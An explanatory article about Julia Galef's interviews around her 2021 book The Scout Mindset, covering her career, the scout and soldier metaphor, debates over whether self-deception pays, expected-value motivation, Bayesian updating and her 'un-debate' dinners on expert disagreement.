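# Julia Galef's interviews around The Scout Mindset, from 80,000 Hours to EconTalk

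## Julia Galef, her book and the interviews

Julia Galef (born 1983) is an American writer and podcaster who focuses on how people form their beliefs and how they might do it better. Her book *The Scout Mindset: Why Some People See Things Clearly and Others Don't* came out on 13 April 2021. Around that date she explained its argument on several podcasts and in one written interview. She had discussed some of the same ideas in 2017, while still writing the book, in a conversation with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good.

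The interviews are mostly about self-deception and about disagreement on high-stakes questions. They also touch on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to do good, and the rationalist community, a loose network, much of it online, devoted to improving reasoning and decisions. Galef belongs to both. Artificial intelligence comes up only briefly.

### Career

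Galef earned a statistics degree from Columbia University in 2005, according to *Julia Galef*, her contributor biography at Scientific American. She at first meant to become an academic. In *Julia Galef on making humanity more rational, what EA does wrong* (2017), the 80,000 Hours interview, she told Rob Wiblin that she spent several years as a research assistant to social scientists, then started a doctorate in economics and left after one year. She left because she thought of herself as a generalist and because she had seen too much of how some papers were produced. One professor told her, without embarrassment, about running small surveys in advance to find which wording of a question would produce the desired result in the published study.

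She then worked as a freelance journalist in New York, with some help from her parents. For about a year and a half she thought she would go into urban design and architecture. She was put off because designers were confused or annoyed when she asked what evidence they had for a project. Scientists loved the question, so she moved to science journalism.

In 2010 she and Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher, launched *Rationally Speaking*, the official podcast of the New York City Skeptics, a group that promotes science education. Pigliucci left in 2015 and she carried on alone, according to the EA Forum's *Julia Galef*. By 2017 a typical episode had about 35,000 listeners. She told Wiblin that her underlying aim in choosing guests was to promote a way of thinking about knowledge, and that she most liked moments when a guest had no stock answer and had to think on the spot.

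In 2012 she, Anna Salamon, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills in workshops. She was its president until 2016, when she left to write. By the time of the Wiblin interview she was also a part-time contractor for Open Philanthropy, a large funder, on a project about why experts disagree. She stressed that this was a contract, not a grant, and that the funder vets contractors much less strictly. Penguin Random House's undated author biography, *Julia Galef*, also lists her as an adviser to OpenAI.

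### What the two mindsets are

Galef used the metaphor of the soldier and the scout before the book came out. It appears in her February 2016 TED talk, which has had over four million views, and in *Why scout mindset is crucial to good judgment*, a talk that the EA Forum lists under April of the same year.

In Noahpinion's *Julia Galef*, a written interview with the economics blogger Noah Smith, Galef defined scout mindset as "the motivation to see things as they are ...". She defined soldier mindset most fully in her conversation with Spencer Greenberg, *Scout and Soldier Mindsets (with Julia Galef)* (2021), as the motivation to defend "your pre-existing beliefs", or whatever you would like to be true, against evidence that threatens them. In The Decision Lab's *Soldiers and Scouts with Julia Galef*, she said that cognitive scientists call soldier mindset directionally motivated reasoning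 and scout mindset accuracy-motivated reasoning.

Both definitions are about motive, not intelligence, knowledge or being right, so a scout can draw a bad map and a soldier may happen to be defending something true. Galef told Sean Carroll in *Julia Galef on Openness, Bias, and Rationality* that a scout may well hope to find a bridge across the river, so long as the scout doesn't draw one on the map where there is none.

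Her main illustration, which opens the book, is the Dreyfus affair. As she told it on The Jordan Harbinger Show, the French army learned in the late nineteenth century that someone in its upper ranks was passing secrets to Germany, when a French spy found a crumpled memo in a wastebasket at the German embassy. The investigators soon fixed on Alfred Dreyfus, the only Jewish member of the general staff. When they searched his home and found nothing, they concluded that he had hidden the evidence well. Their own handwriting analyst matched his writing to the memo. An outside analyst thought the match poor, but they dismissed his opinion because he worked for the Bank of France, where there were many Jews. Dreyfus was sentenced to life imprisonment on Devil's Island.

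A year later Colonel Picquart took over the department, read the file and saw how weak the case was. More memos had turned up after the conviction, which should have raised doubts about it. His colleagues suggested that Dreyfus had taught another spy to imitate his handwriting. Picquart persisted, although the army jailed him for it. In the end Dreyfus was free and the real spy had fled.

Picquart is a good example because he was an antisemite who disliked Dreyfus but followed the evidence anyway, so his actions are hard to explain as loyalty to a friend or a cause. But the case is almost too clear to help people spot soldier mindset in themselves, because everyone now knows who was innocent. The investigators presumably felt that they were following the evidence too. Galef acknowledges this difficulty, and told Harbinger that being biased never feels like being biased at the time.

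Galef said more than once that people do not divide into two kinds, although her book's subtitle makes it sound as if they do. She joked to Harbinger that she had wanted a longer subtitle, about why some people in some contexts see things somewhat more clearly on average, but that her editor had refused it. She did tell Auren Hoffman, in another interview, that some people are better than others at being scouts about difficult topics, and part of the book's aim was to find out what they do right. But everyone is a mixture of scout and soldier, and the mixture changes with the topic, the company and the day. Her example for Harbinger was a financial trader who tests his assumptions about the market all day, then goes home and refuses to hear that there might be a problem in his relationship.

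Talking with Greenberg, Galef described two competing motives, the wish to know the truth and the wish to believe some particular thing, and said the stronger one wins. Someone looking up the address of an appointment needs the right answer and has no reason to prefer a particular one. In politics, a true belief brings people almost no direct benefit, while believing their own side is right feels good and helps them stay on good terms with friends. Deciding whether to leave a partner falls in between. The answer matters a great deal, but one possible answer means doing something painful soon, so people go back and forth.

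### Where the metaphor comes from and where it stops

Galef took the soldier metaphor from ordinary English. People talk about supporting or buttressing beliefs, as if they were fortifications, and about arguments as attacks that poke holes in the other side's case or shoot it down. Changing one's mind therefore sounds like losing. To concede a point, she told Carroll, is to cede territory, and to admit something is to let the enemy in through the gates. She credited the observation to the linguist George Lakoff, who wrote *Metaphors We Live By* with Mark Johnson. She combined the soldier with the scout's map, which comes from the old philosophical reminder that a map is never the same thing as the territory.

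Galef had considered using a judge and a lawyer instead, as other writers had. She objected that a judge only weighs what the parties bring into court, and she wanted a figure who goes out looking for evidence.

The military metaphor also has drawbacks, and Carroll, a physicist, identified the main one. An army needs soldiers, probably more of them than scouts, and a soldier who stops mid-battle to ask whether the war is just will not be much help in winning it. He asked whether it might be too much work for everybody to be a scout. Galef granted that the metaphor has this unfortunate connotation, but said the two terms cover only "how do you decide what to believe", not whether a person acts. An entrepreneur makes the best decision she can in the time available, acts on it, and reconsiders at the quarterly meeting or when sales are surprisingly low. She has a map, but she only needs to look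 at it when there is something to decide.

Brooke Struck, who hosted the Decision Lab interview, raised a related objection: if scouts respond to evidence, shouldn't a company founder change course at every setback? Galef replied that dropping an idea at the first difficulty can be a rationalisation too. A scout can persevere or give up, as long as they have thought honestly about which makes more sense. The scout draws the map in pencil, but some lines are much firmer than others. Galef said she was surer of gravity than of getting home for Christmas.

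This narrowing means that decisiveness, persistence and loyalty, which people admire in real soldiers, are no evidence against her thesis. It is also easy to miss. In the description that Mindscape, Carroll's podcast, published with the episode on 19 April 2021, soldiers believe what they are told and march toward a goal, but Galef's definition includes neither obedience nor marching. The narrowing would fail if people could not act wholeheartedly without first persuading themselves that they would succeed, which is why much of her case against self-deception is about motivation.

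Smith found another place where the metaphor fails. Real scouts and soldiers serve in the same army, so he asked what their common enemy was. Galef told him that he was pushing the limits of the metaphor. She had used the two roles without the war that scouts and soldiers fight together.

### The interviews

Wiblin recorded the 80,000 Hours interview with Galef at the Effective Altruism Global conference in San Francisco and published it on 13 September 2017, three and a half years before the book. A 2019 episode on the same feed repeats a *Rationally Speaking* episode in which Galef questions Wiblin about 80,000 Hours' career advice. The EA Forum's profile of Galef, last edited in August 2022, lists only the 2017 interview, and no 80,000 Hours interview with her from the year of the book has been found.

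Most of the book interviews fall within five weeks in April and May 2021. Besides Greenberg, Carroll and Smith, her hosts included the economist Russ Roberts, in *Julia Galef on the Scout Mindset* (2021), and two journalists on Vox podcasts, Dylan Matthews, in *How to be wrong less often* (2021), and Matt Yglesias, in *Think like a scout*. Later in the year she appeared on Two Pages with MBS, a podcast whose guests read aloud from a favourite book, in *2PPwMBS Julia Galef Transcript* (2021), and at a public Heterodox Academy event, *Why Our Brains Deceive Us (And How To Think Better)* (2021). The Noahpinion interview is undated, but someone had linked to it by 19 April in a MetaFilter discussion thread, *What's the Unit of Interestingness?* (2021).

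| Released | Host and outlet | Format | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September 2017 | Wiblin, 80,000 Hours | Podcast, full transcript | Expert disagreement, her career, mistakes in effective altruism |
| 15 April 2021 | Greenberg, Clearer Thinking | Podcast, full transcript | Whether self-deception pays, two kinds of confidence |
| 19 April 2021 | Carroll, Mindscape | Podcast, full transcript | Weighing evidence, changing one's mind, identity |
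| By 19 April 2021 | Smith, Noahpinion | Written questions and answers | Overconfidence, scientific method, persuasion |
| 29 April 2021 | Matthews, Vox Conversations | Podcast, condensed transcript | How minds deceive themselves |
| 17 May 2021 | Roberts, EconTalk | Podcast, transcript | Biases and the difficulty of objectivity |
| August 2021 | Two Pages with MBS | Podcast, transcript | A reading from a favourite book |
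| 6 December 2021 | Kyle Vitale, Heterodox Academy | Public conversation | Learning from people one disagrees with |
| 2021, exact day uncertain | Yglesias, The Weeds | Podcast | Confidence, uncertainty, arguing online |

Galef's interviews did not come out in the order she recorded them. Roberts recorded his on 5 April, eight days before the book's publication, and released it on 17 May. Greenberg's and Carroll's episodes came out just after the book, but in both it is still described as forthcoming. Reviewers had not yet responded, so in these three conversations, which are among the longest, Galef was answering objections that she had thought of herself or that her hosts raised.

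The full transcripts, which also exist for the undated Harbinger and Decision Lab interviews, allow exact quotation and keep the false starts and second thoughts of live speech. Galef's answers to Smith are tidier because she wrote them. Vox published its printed version of the Matthews interview, *The book that changed how I think about thinking* (2021), on 3 May. Matthews noted there that it had been cut for brevity and clarity, so it is less reliable as a record of her exact words.

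When Smith asked what she would do next, Galef said she was travelling around the country with her fiancé, spending a month in each place, and wanted to return to her experiments with productive debate, which the pandemic had interrupted. On 3 December 2021 she guest-hosted *The Ezra Klein Show* for *Predicting the Future Is Possible. ‘Superforecasters’ Know How* (2021), a conversation with Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. Her last episode of *Rationally Speaking*, with the economist Michael Faye on whether cash is the best way to help the poor, followed on 23 December, according to *Julia Galef*, an undated wiki article about her. The interviews show what she thought up to the end of 2021, and she may have revised some of it since.

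## Whether people are better off deceiving themselves

Galef told Carroll that her book took so long partly because she kept looking for challenges to its thesis. Hosts most often objected that soldier mindset might be good for people. Carroll closed his interview by asking whether it is rational to be rational. Smith, in the Noahpinion interview, asked whether entrepreneurs succeed because they are overconfident. Greenberg asked whether people who defend their tribe's beliefs are simply acting in their own interest, and Galef said this was one of the best objections she knew.

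### Rational irrationality

Her name for the objection, rational irrationality, comes from the economist Bryan Caplan. It depends on two senses of "rational". Epistemic rationality means reasoning in ways that make one's beliefs more accurate. Instrumental rationality means choosing in ways that achieve one's goals, whatever they are. As Galef explained it to Greenberg, the argument goes roughly like this:

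1. Accuracy and success can come apart, so a false belief sometimes serves a person better than a true one.
2. People sense, without working it out, when to look for the truth and when to deceive themselves.
3. They can do so because evolution shaped human minds to serve their owners' interests.
4. People therefore already seek the truth about as much as is good for them, and nobody should expect to gain by seeking more.

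If that is right, she admitted, a book about scout mindset has little to offer.

Galef does not dispute that false beliefs can be useful. In *Soldiers and Scouts*, a talk in San Francisco, she described reason as having evolved partly to find out what is true and partly to defend "false-but-strategically-useful" ideas (Galef, 2018). But she rejects the idea that people are good at judging when to do which.

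Caplan's own argument relies less on evolution. In *My Best Interview Ever*, a Bet On It post about his EconTalk appearance, he lists among the highlights why voters learn less from their mistakes than consumers do, and why he calls irrationality "political pollution". A consumer who is wrong about a car suffers the consequences, while the harm from a voter's mistake about tariffs falls almost entirely on other people. This argument requires only that people grow careless about truth when being wrong does them little harm. Galef agrees that this happens in politics, so she needs a separate argument for politics.

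While interviewing Caplan, Roberts described criticising the minimum wage at a picnic and noticing the other guests inch away from him on the blanket. His criticism lost him some company and gained him nothing that afternoon, whether or not he was right. Roberts later interviewed Galef for 67 minutes about biases and objectivity. The published description lists only these themes and includes none of Roberts's own doubts.

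### Her replies

Galef's main reply is that present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate consequences and too little to later ones, affects what people believe as well as what they do. It leads people to eat the cupcake and put off the paper. Similarly, deciding that they were right feels good immediately, while admitting a mistake feels bad immediately and helps only later, by making them less likely to repeat it. So people probably choose the comfortable belief more often than is good for them.

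Present bias is a good reason to think that people deceive themselves too much, but it doesn't show by how much. The argument also applies only where the comfort comes first and the harm later. An entrepreneur's illusions are supposed to benefit her over years of hard work, and if they do, present bias is no reason to think she has too many of them.

Galef also doubts that anyone can foresee what harm a false belief will do, because a change in one belief spreads to others. She gives Greenberg the example of a man who convinces himself that he is very attractive. He then has to explain why so few women want to date him, and decides that women are shallow. When people tell him he is wrong about women, he decides that everyone is repeating what is socially acceptable.

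That example is invented, but she also gave Carroll a real one. Joshua Harris, a pastor, was about 21 when he wrote *I Kissed Dating Goodbye*, which told young Christians to avoid romance before marriage. Readers later told him the book had harmed them, and for years he discounted what they said. By Galef's account, he also held an unexamined belief that well-meaning people do not cause harm. He reconsidered the book only after he came to regret how he had handled an abuse scandal in his congregation. His comforting belief about good intentions had kept him from seeing a problem elsewhere.

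Galef argues that thinking is a habit. Admitting a political error, such as one about immigration, may bring no direct benefit, but it is practice for admitting one about a business plan or a relationship. Greenberg compared self-deception about politics with homeopathy. Taking it for a cold does little harm, but someone who gets used to it may rely on it when seriously ill.

The evidence that the habit carries over is thin. Galef told Hoffman that poker players and people in quantitative finance are overrepresented among the best scouts she knows, because they make money when they are right and lose it when they are wrong. That suggests incentives matter a great deal. She also thinks some people are better scouts across the board because they are curious, even-tempered or proud of their intellectual honesty, but they may have been like that before any practice. The trader in her Harbinger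 interview gets plenty of practice at work, but it doesn't seem to help him at home.

One of her own techniques even counts slightly in favour of rational irrationality. She borrowed from the psychologist Robert Kurzban the idea that people often talk to themselves like a company's press secretary, who only needs plausible claims, when they should think like its board, which has to live with the results. To switch roles when she feels sure she was right in an argument with her partner, she imagines staking $1,000 that a reasonable stranger would agree with her without knowing which side was hers. Often her confidence drops. But if even imaginary stakes make people more honest, people do adjust their truth-seeking to the stakes, much as Caplan's term implies. Galef could answer that the argument already had real stakes, which hadn't been enough to make her honest.

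### How much she claims

Galef told Carroll that people would be better off if they were "at least somewhat more truth-seeking" than they are by default. She did not claim that the truth always makes people better off, and said she had never heard an adequate defence of that view. In the Noahpinion interview, she said that people overestimate the benefits of soldier mindset and can usually get those benefits in some other way.

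Galef herself raised a difficulty with even this modest claim when Hoffman asked what might go wrong if everyone became 30% more scout-like. Someone thinking of starting a company may wrongly believe both that success is certain and that failure would be devastating. Losing only the first illusion may leave them worse off.

Suppose success has a value of 100 to her and failure a value of −5, but she believes failure's value is −50, and her true chance of success is 30%. If she thinks success is certain, she goes ahead. If she learns the odds but still overestimates how bad failure would be, the expected value is 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5, and she stays in her job. If she corrects both beliefs, it is 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 5 = 26.5, and she goes ahead.

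Galef predicted that really good scouts would not become timid, because they would also see that most risks are less frightening than they look. That may be true, but her claim is about small steps from where people are now, and a small step can leave someone at −5.

### Motivation without certainty

The founder's example matters because many people think nobody could do something so hard without believing it will work. Galef calls this the self-belief model of motivation. Her alternative is to be motivated by expected value, the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up.

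She explained it to Greenberg with a die. A six wins $1,000 and any other number loses $1. The player loses five times out of six, but the expected value of a roll is $1,000 × 1/6 − $1 × 5/6, or about $166, so a person can want to play without believing that a six is coming.

Before Jeff Bezos left Wall Street to found Amazon, he estimated that about 10% of internet start-ups succeed, adjusted upward for his own talent and his idea, and gave himself about a 30% chance. Then he imagined looking back at age 80 and decided that he would be proud to have tried. Elon Musk gave Tesla and SpaceX each about a 10% chance of success. He thought that even if the companies failed, Tesla might stop people from thinking of electric cars as golf carts, and SpaceX might leave some later company closer to reaching other planets.

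Greenberg added that people can try more than once. Galef made the same point to Hoffman with the example of a founder who can afford five attempts, each with a 30% chance of success. She couldn't work out the overall chance in her head, but if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Greenberg and Galef expected founders to improve with practice, which would raise the figure. But 83% is too high if a single cause, such as the founder being bad at running companies, could make all five attempts fail.

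Galef thinks expected value matters when people decide whether to take a big risk, or look back and ask whether the decision was a good one. She does not think it motivates them from day to day, when they work for the next milestone or to deal with the latest emergency.

The die example makes the decision look easier than it is, because losing costs only a dollar. The bet would be worth taking even if the chance of winning were one in a thousand. A start-up can take years of someone's life. Hoffman pointed out that Bezos himself was well protected, because he would have lost only a few years of a very good salary and could almost certainly have had his old job back. Galef agreed, and added that experience, contacts and enjoyment belong in the calculation too. Someone with debts and no job to return to might do the same calculation honestly and conclude that the start-up isn't worth the risk.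 A scout would then be sensible not to start the company, but this means the method does not replace the reckless optimism that might have got it started.

Taking good long shots while being realistic about the odds may also not suit everyone's temperament. A commenter on the Noahpinion interview had done mathematical research as a graduate student, which meant trying many proof strategies that probably wouldn't work. The commenter found this dispiriting despite loving mathematics, and suspected that most people find it much easier to delude themselves about their chances.

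Greenberg noticed that if Tesla and SpaceX were independent bets, each with the 10% chance of success Musk gave it, the chance of both succeeding was 1%, so perhaps Musk had been underconfident. Galef had wondered about that too. She thought Amazon, as a single case, didn't show whether Bezos had been overconfident or underconfident. Musk's 10% for SpaceX was his estimate of the chance of just reaching orbit, which the company had done. He had never defined success for Tesla, but it had at least not failed. She concluded that he may well have been underconfident, which she called "a weird thing to say about Elon Musk".

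The inference is weaker than it looks. Imagine a hundred founders who each start two companies, and each company has a true 10% chance of success. On average, one founder succeeds twice, and there is about a 63% chance that at least one does. Journalists interview that founder, and authors write about him. His record would make his estimates look underconfident even if they had been exactly right. Musk's companies also weren't independent, since they had the same founder.

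The same problem limits how far Bezos and Musk support Galef's argument. She told Hoffman that Bezos was "kind of like an existence proof", which is about right, because one highly motivated founder who wasn't certain of success is enough to refute the claim that founders must be. But two examples cannot show that realistic founders do better on average, or even as well. Showing that would require estimates that many founders wrote down at the start, including those whose companies have been forgotten. The venture capitalist who told Greenberg that founders have to believe completely in their start-ups was presumably also generalising from the founders he had noticed.

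### Two kinds of confidence

Founders also have to win over investors, employees and the press. Galef used to assume that they therefore had to choose between being honest about uncertainty and getting people to follow them. She now thinks that people confuse two kinds of confidence. Epistemic confidence is how certain someone is that a claim is true. Social confidence is self-assurance, which includes a firm tone, good posture, ease in company and a readiness to take charge. She told Greenberg that, according to the research, social confidence makes people trust and follow someone, while epistemic confidence hardly matters.

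Bezos is again her main example. He told early investors that Amazon had about a 70% chance of failing and that they should be willing to lose all their money. Galef collected the reasons people gave for investing anyway. They mentioned his passion, his intelligence and how well he knew the market, and one venture capitalist remembered his energy as he came bouncing down the steps. This is better evidence than a founder's later memory of his own doubts, because Bezos gave his odds to people who were deciding whether to invest. But her evidence leaves out anyone who heard those odds and decided not to invest.

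Greenberg advised finding the nearest statement one fully believes and saying it with conviction. For example, "our goal is to be the best in the world" is true and sounds almost the same as "we're going to be the best in the world," which is probably false. Galef said that Bezos does this in interviews, where he won't promise success but is sure that Amazon is doing everything it can.

There is also some evidence that being too certain makes people less persuasive. *Drop Your Intellectual Defenses*, economist Arnold Kling's review of the book, quotes Galef's account of a moot court study in which law students argued randomly assigned sides. After reading the materials, the students became confident that their side was morally and legally right. Those who were more confident lost more often, perhaps, Galef suggests, because they had not prepared for rebuttals. But the students' confidence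 was not randomly assigned, so weaker students may simply have been surer of themselves.

Smith had quoted Yeats's line about the best lacking all conviction, and Galef conceded in the Noahpinion interview that a soldier has the advantage with audiences who mostly want entertainment or agreement. Honesty about weak points helps with listeners who are discerning or already sceptical. Separating the two kinds of confidence is therefore more useful to someone raising money from careful investors than to someone addressing a rally.

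### Regret and happiness

The remaining defence of self-deception is that people need it to live with themselves. Galef's example is *Mistakes Were Made (But Not by Me)*, by the social psychologists Carol Tavris and Elliot Aronson. They write mostly about the harm that self-justification does, but towards the end they say people need some of it, because otherwise regret over their bad choices would torment them. Galef told Carroll that there must be a third way, in which people accept that they made a mistake and are all right anyway.

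Galef thinks people miss comforting thoughts that are also true because they take the first comfort they find. She compared this to a child handing lunch money to a bully. Handing it over avoids a beating that day, but the child could also learn to fight, change schools or get the bully caught. Similarly, someone who has lost a job can say it was for the best, which may be false, or notice that there is now time to try something else, which is true. When Galef starts to suspect she is losing an argument, she reminds herself that conceding will make people trust her more next time, and that she can use her opponent's good points in later arguments.

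Greenberg called this reframing and distinguished it from delusion. A friend of his used to tell herself that everything happened to her exactly as it needed to, and he worried that she would stop trying to prevent bad things from happening again. Galef was astonished at how many people miss the distinction. They say happiness requires delusion, then give an example of someone who merely dwells on the good parts.

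Galef's evidence for the third way, looking for a comfort that is also true, is that she knows people who can shrug off their mistakes. She allows that there may be exceptions. Her examples show that some people can do it, but they don't settle whether someone in the middle of a divorce or a lawsuit can, since the search takes effort at a time when any comfort will do.

Smith had also mentioned the idea that excessive realism is a hallmark of depression. Galef answered in the Noahpinion interview that the research claiming that self-deceivers are happier is "really not very good". She was willing to believe that self-deception can make people happy, at least for a while, but not because of those studies. She didn't name the studies or say what was wrong with them, so readers have only her judgement to go on. If the studies are as weak as she thinks, they are also no evidence that self-deception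 makes people unhappy. Given the distinction between reframing and delusion, it is worth checking whether a study counts looking on the bright side as self-deception. Such a study could easily find that self-deceivers are happier, and that result would not count against her view.

The other claim to test is that scouts see more accurately. Jon Baron's scale of actively open-minded thinking comes close to measuring scout mindset. Galef told Carroll that one item is whether people should change their minds when they meet evidence against their beliefs, and that many people answer no. But the scale measures what people think good reasoning is, not whether they reason that way. Galef had learned how much the two can differ when Rudy Giuliani turned out to be the source of a good quotation she had found about changing one's mind in response to evidence.

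A better test is whether people who score high on the scale make more accurate forecasts, since a forecast's accuracy doesn't depend on what the forecaster claims to believe. Forecasting researcher Tetlock likened Galef's scouts to his "superforecasters" in a tweet of 14 April 2021, cited on the EA Forum. He is well placed to judge, but his praise doesn't measure how accurately scouts forecast.

### Whether groups need soldiers

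Kling suspects that soldier mindset is hard to give up because it is good for groups. Self-doubt may help an individual, but a society that rewards loyalty and stifles dissent might, up to a point, outlast one where "anything goes".

Kling quotes a passage from Galef's book that replies to a similar argument. Our instincts undervalue truth, she writes, because they evolved in a world that suited the soldier better. The modern world increasingly rewards seeing clearly, and people's happiness depends less on fitting into the group they were born into. In other words, people who disagree with their group can now leave it. The former graduate student who commented on the Noahpinion interview thought leaving was harder than this suggests, since many people's work and friendships depend on communities that ostracise anyone who questions certain beliefs. Even if leaving were easy, Galef's reply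 wouldn't answer Kling's question about what happens to the group, because it is about the person who leaves.

Galef said elsewhere that scout mindset covers only what people believe. A group can therefore ask its members for sacrifice without asking them to believe anything false. For example, a crew can carry out the captain's order even if half of them think it is a mistake. She also argued to Carroll that stifling doubt has drawbacks for a group. Some scientists think each of them should be the biggest advocate for their own theory and let the competition determine who is right. Galef doubted this would work in the social sciences, where experiments rarely settle anything and few people examine the arguments closely.

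But science is a group effort to find things out. An army or a church may depend on a shared belief to hold it together, and her argument doesn't show that either would survive if its members began to examine that belief honestly. Kling gives no evidence that they wouldn't. The answer probably depends on the belief. A nation may suffer little harm from a flattering story about its founders, but it could lose a war by overestimating its army.

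## Disputes over politics, science and AI

Galef once hoped that teaching people logic and probability would make them more rational. But on politically charged questions, people who know more science often disagree more.

### The graph of despair

Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, measured people's scientific knowledge, basic reasoning and politics, and asked whether they agreed that the Earth is getting warmer in large part because of human activity. Galef calls his result the "graph of despair". She told Carroll that liberals and conservatives with the lowest science scores agreed at similar rates, perhaps 30% or 40%. In the top 1%, almost all Democrats agreed, but only about 20% of conservatives did. She was quoting from memory, so the figures are approximate.

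Carroll noticed that most of the gap comes from Democrats agreeing more, not from conservatives agreeing less. Galef accepted this, but said that even a small fall in conservatives' agreement is shocking to anyone who expected education to bring the two sides together.

The usual explanation, which Galef thinks Kahan himself has sometimes given, is that clever and well-informed people are better at justifying what they want to believe. Galef thinks it more likely that people who know a lot of science also tend to care more about politics, so they know which answer their side expects and have a stronger motive to give it. People with low scores may be just as able to deceive themselves but have less reason to do so on this question.

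Carroll found both explanations plausible and wanted data that controlled for political engagement. If the gap still widened with knowledge among people who follow politics equally closely, that would favour the usual explanation, and if it didn't, Galef's. The graph also compares different people at one time, so it can't show what happens to one person who learns more science.

Galef relies on a weaker claim, that knowing a lot about a subject does not protect anyone from motivated reasoning about it. She thinks this is worth saying because experts tend to assume they are protected. But the graph alone doesn't quite establish even the weaker claim, since knowledgeable people on the two sides might honestly start with different views about which scientists to trust.

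### Weighing one piece of evidence

Galef's standard for how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability. It starts from a prior, the confidence one has in a claim before seeing the evidence. In terms of odds, the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Galef doesn't expect people to know these probabilities, but she told Carroll that a rough guess is better than what people do by default.

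Galef gives the example of a news article about a woman at a technology company who missed a promotion because she was a woman. She thinks this is only weak evidence that the technology industry is unusually sexist, because in any big industry it will happen to someone. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader initially sees a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that the industry is unusually sexist. Suppose also that the chance of at least one such article appearing is 99% if the industry is unusually sexist and 95% if it is no worse than others. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so the reader should move from 50% to about 51%.

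How the reader found the case matters a great deal. Suppose instead that a woman picked at random from the industry had missed a promotion because of sexism. If this happens to 10% of women in an unusually sexist industry and 5% elsewhere, the likelihood ratio is 2, and a reader who thought there was a 50% chance that the industry was unusually sexist should raise that to about 67%. A woman in a news story could have had exactly the same experience, but journalists look for such cases rather than choosing women at random.

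Carroll added that if evidence would have raised a person's confidence in a claim, its absence has to lower that confidence. Galef's example of someone breaking this rule was Earl Warren, who urged Congress during the Second World War to intern Japanese Americans. (She thought he was governor of California at the time, but he was still its attorney general.) When someone pointed out that there had been no sign of sabotage, Warren took this as further confirmation of a plot, reasoning that the plotters were hiding it well.

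Suppose Warren had started with a 10% belief in a plot, and a real plot had a 50% chance of staying hidden for that long. Without a plot there would be no sabotage to find, so the absence of sabotage was half as likely with a plot as without one, and his belief should have fallen to about 5%. If plotters were certain to stay hidden, the absence would be equally likely either way, and his belief should have stayed at 10%. The absence could count in favour of a plot only if loyal residents were more likely than plotters to do something that looked like sabotage.

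People can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to change a belief when they get new evidence, but not what to believe beforehand. Galef said that these initial beliefs, or priors, come from upbringing, friends, reading and everything else in a person's life, and are probably wrong in many ways. She claimed only that people who update in roughly this way will end up more accurate than if they hadn't.

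A low prior is also a legitimate reason to ignore something. Carroll gave the example of the EmDrive, a supposed spaceship engine that works without propellant and would violate the conservation of momentum. Galef saw nothing dishonest in Carroll saying this is too unlikely to be worth his time. She thought it worse to invent a weak technical objection to justify dismissing it. She becomes suspicious of herself if she gets angry at other people for investigating an idea, or if she won't consider one that sensible people she trusts think deserves attention.

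Galef told Noah Smith in the Noahpinion interview that in February 2020 some smart friends were worried that Covid would become a huge, disruptive pandemic, and that she had thought this very unlikely without much reason. She blamed normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that things will go on as they always have. She thought that if she had pressed herself, she would probably have realised that she couldn't defend her view. The error had no practical consequences, but she wanted to know which kinds of mistake she tends to make. Smart people also worry about disasters that never happen, so her friends' concern was a reason to look into the question, but not to assume that they were right.

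### Cruxes and un-debates

In 2017, Galef was working on a project for Open Philanthropy about expert disagreement. It dealt with questions that thoughtful, well-informed people disagree on and whose answers affect what people should do. The examples she gave Wiblin included San Francisco's housing crisis and whether ending mass incarceration is feasible or desirable. She talked to experts on different sides, then brought them together over dinner with interested people from technology, finance, government and the media.

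At these dinners Galef looked for cruxes. A crux is an underlying belief that, if changed, would change a person's view of the larger question. For example, someone might think it is fine to eat animals because animals can't suffer, and would change their mind if they learned that animals can. Galef herself thinks that animals suffer. A double crux is one that both sides share, so settling it would settle the argument. CFAR taught a formal procedure for finding double cruxes, with agreement as the goal. Galef's version was looser, partly because easels and whiteboards didn't suit a convivial dinner.

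She also dropped the goal of agreement and asked the guests only to understand each other's models of how the thing in question works and to find where these differed. She said that people who are trying to convert someone make arguments that miss the real reasons for that person's belief. She suspected that trying to understand works better even when the real aim is to change someone's mind.

She sometimes called these dinners "un-debates". At one of them, a guest argued that technology companies' hold on people's attention was a serious threat to human happiness, and that effective altruists, by their own standards, should take it more seriously. The group found three or four major cruxes. One was empirical. Galef was not confident in the data linking app use to depression and anxiety, and said she would have been much more worried if the research had been really solid.

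Another crux was what counts as harm. Galef thought that if people knew how an app affected them, could get help limiting their use, and still chose not to, she couldn't say it was hurting them. The guest replied that technology had shaped people so thoroughly that they could no longer imagine the alternative, so their choices proved little. Studies of depression wouldn't settle this disagreement, but some evidence does bear on it. Later in the interview, Wiblin called Twitter dystopian and admitted that he read it every day. Galef said he was evidence against her belief that people limit their access to things that consistently make them unhappy.

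Wiblin doubted that most disagreements have cruxes. He said people base their judgments on a lifetime of experience, so two people may differ in "a thousand tiny ways", like paintings made with different brushstrokes, with no single difference explaining the disagreement. Galef conceded that people rarely find one double crux that would completely reverse both their views. CFAR taught it that way for the same reason economists teach with simplified examples. The cruxes at her dinner would only have made people less confident in their views.

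This is a large concession, because a crux that only lowers someone's confidence doesn't end the argument. Such a crux can still help people work out which research would be worth doing and when research won't help. Galef said her methods were "far from an RCT" (randomised controlled trial), and she gave no figures on whether her guests ended up with more accurate views. She hoped that within five years about a hundred influential people would have heard the best arguments on both sides of a dozen important questions and revised their views somewhat.

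### Good faith and common ground

These dinners depended on guests who wanted to understand each other. Galef told Greenberg that in most arguments, people reasonably expect an opponent to be trying to beat them, since opponents usually are. Saying "I only want the truth" doesn't help much, because people who want to win say it too. In Bayesian terms, its likelihood ratio is close to 1. She therefore tries to send honest signals, things she would be unlikely to do unless she meant it, such as pointing out weaknesses in her own position or volunteering evidence for the other side.

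Galef had learned something similar from being misread online. She told Wiblin that if she criticises a government programme, readers may take her for a libertarian who hates government, and one sentence denying it won't change their minds. She doesn't think their assumption is entirely irrational, because critics of government programmes are more likely than other people to be libertarians. To overcome it, she has to say more, for example by sincerely praising programmes that worked.

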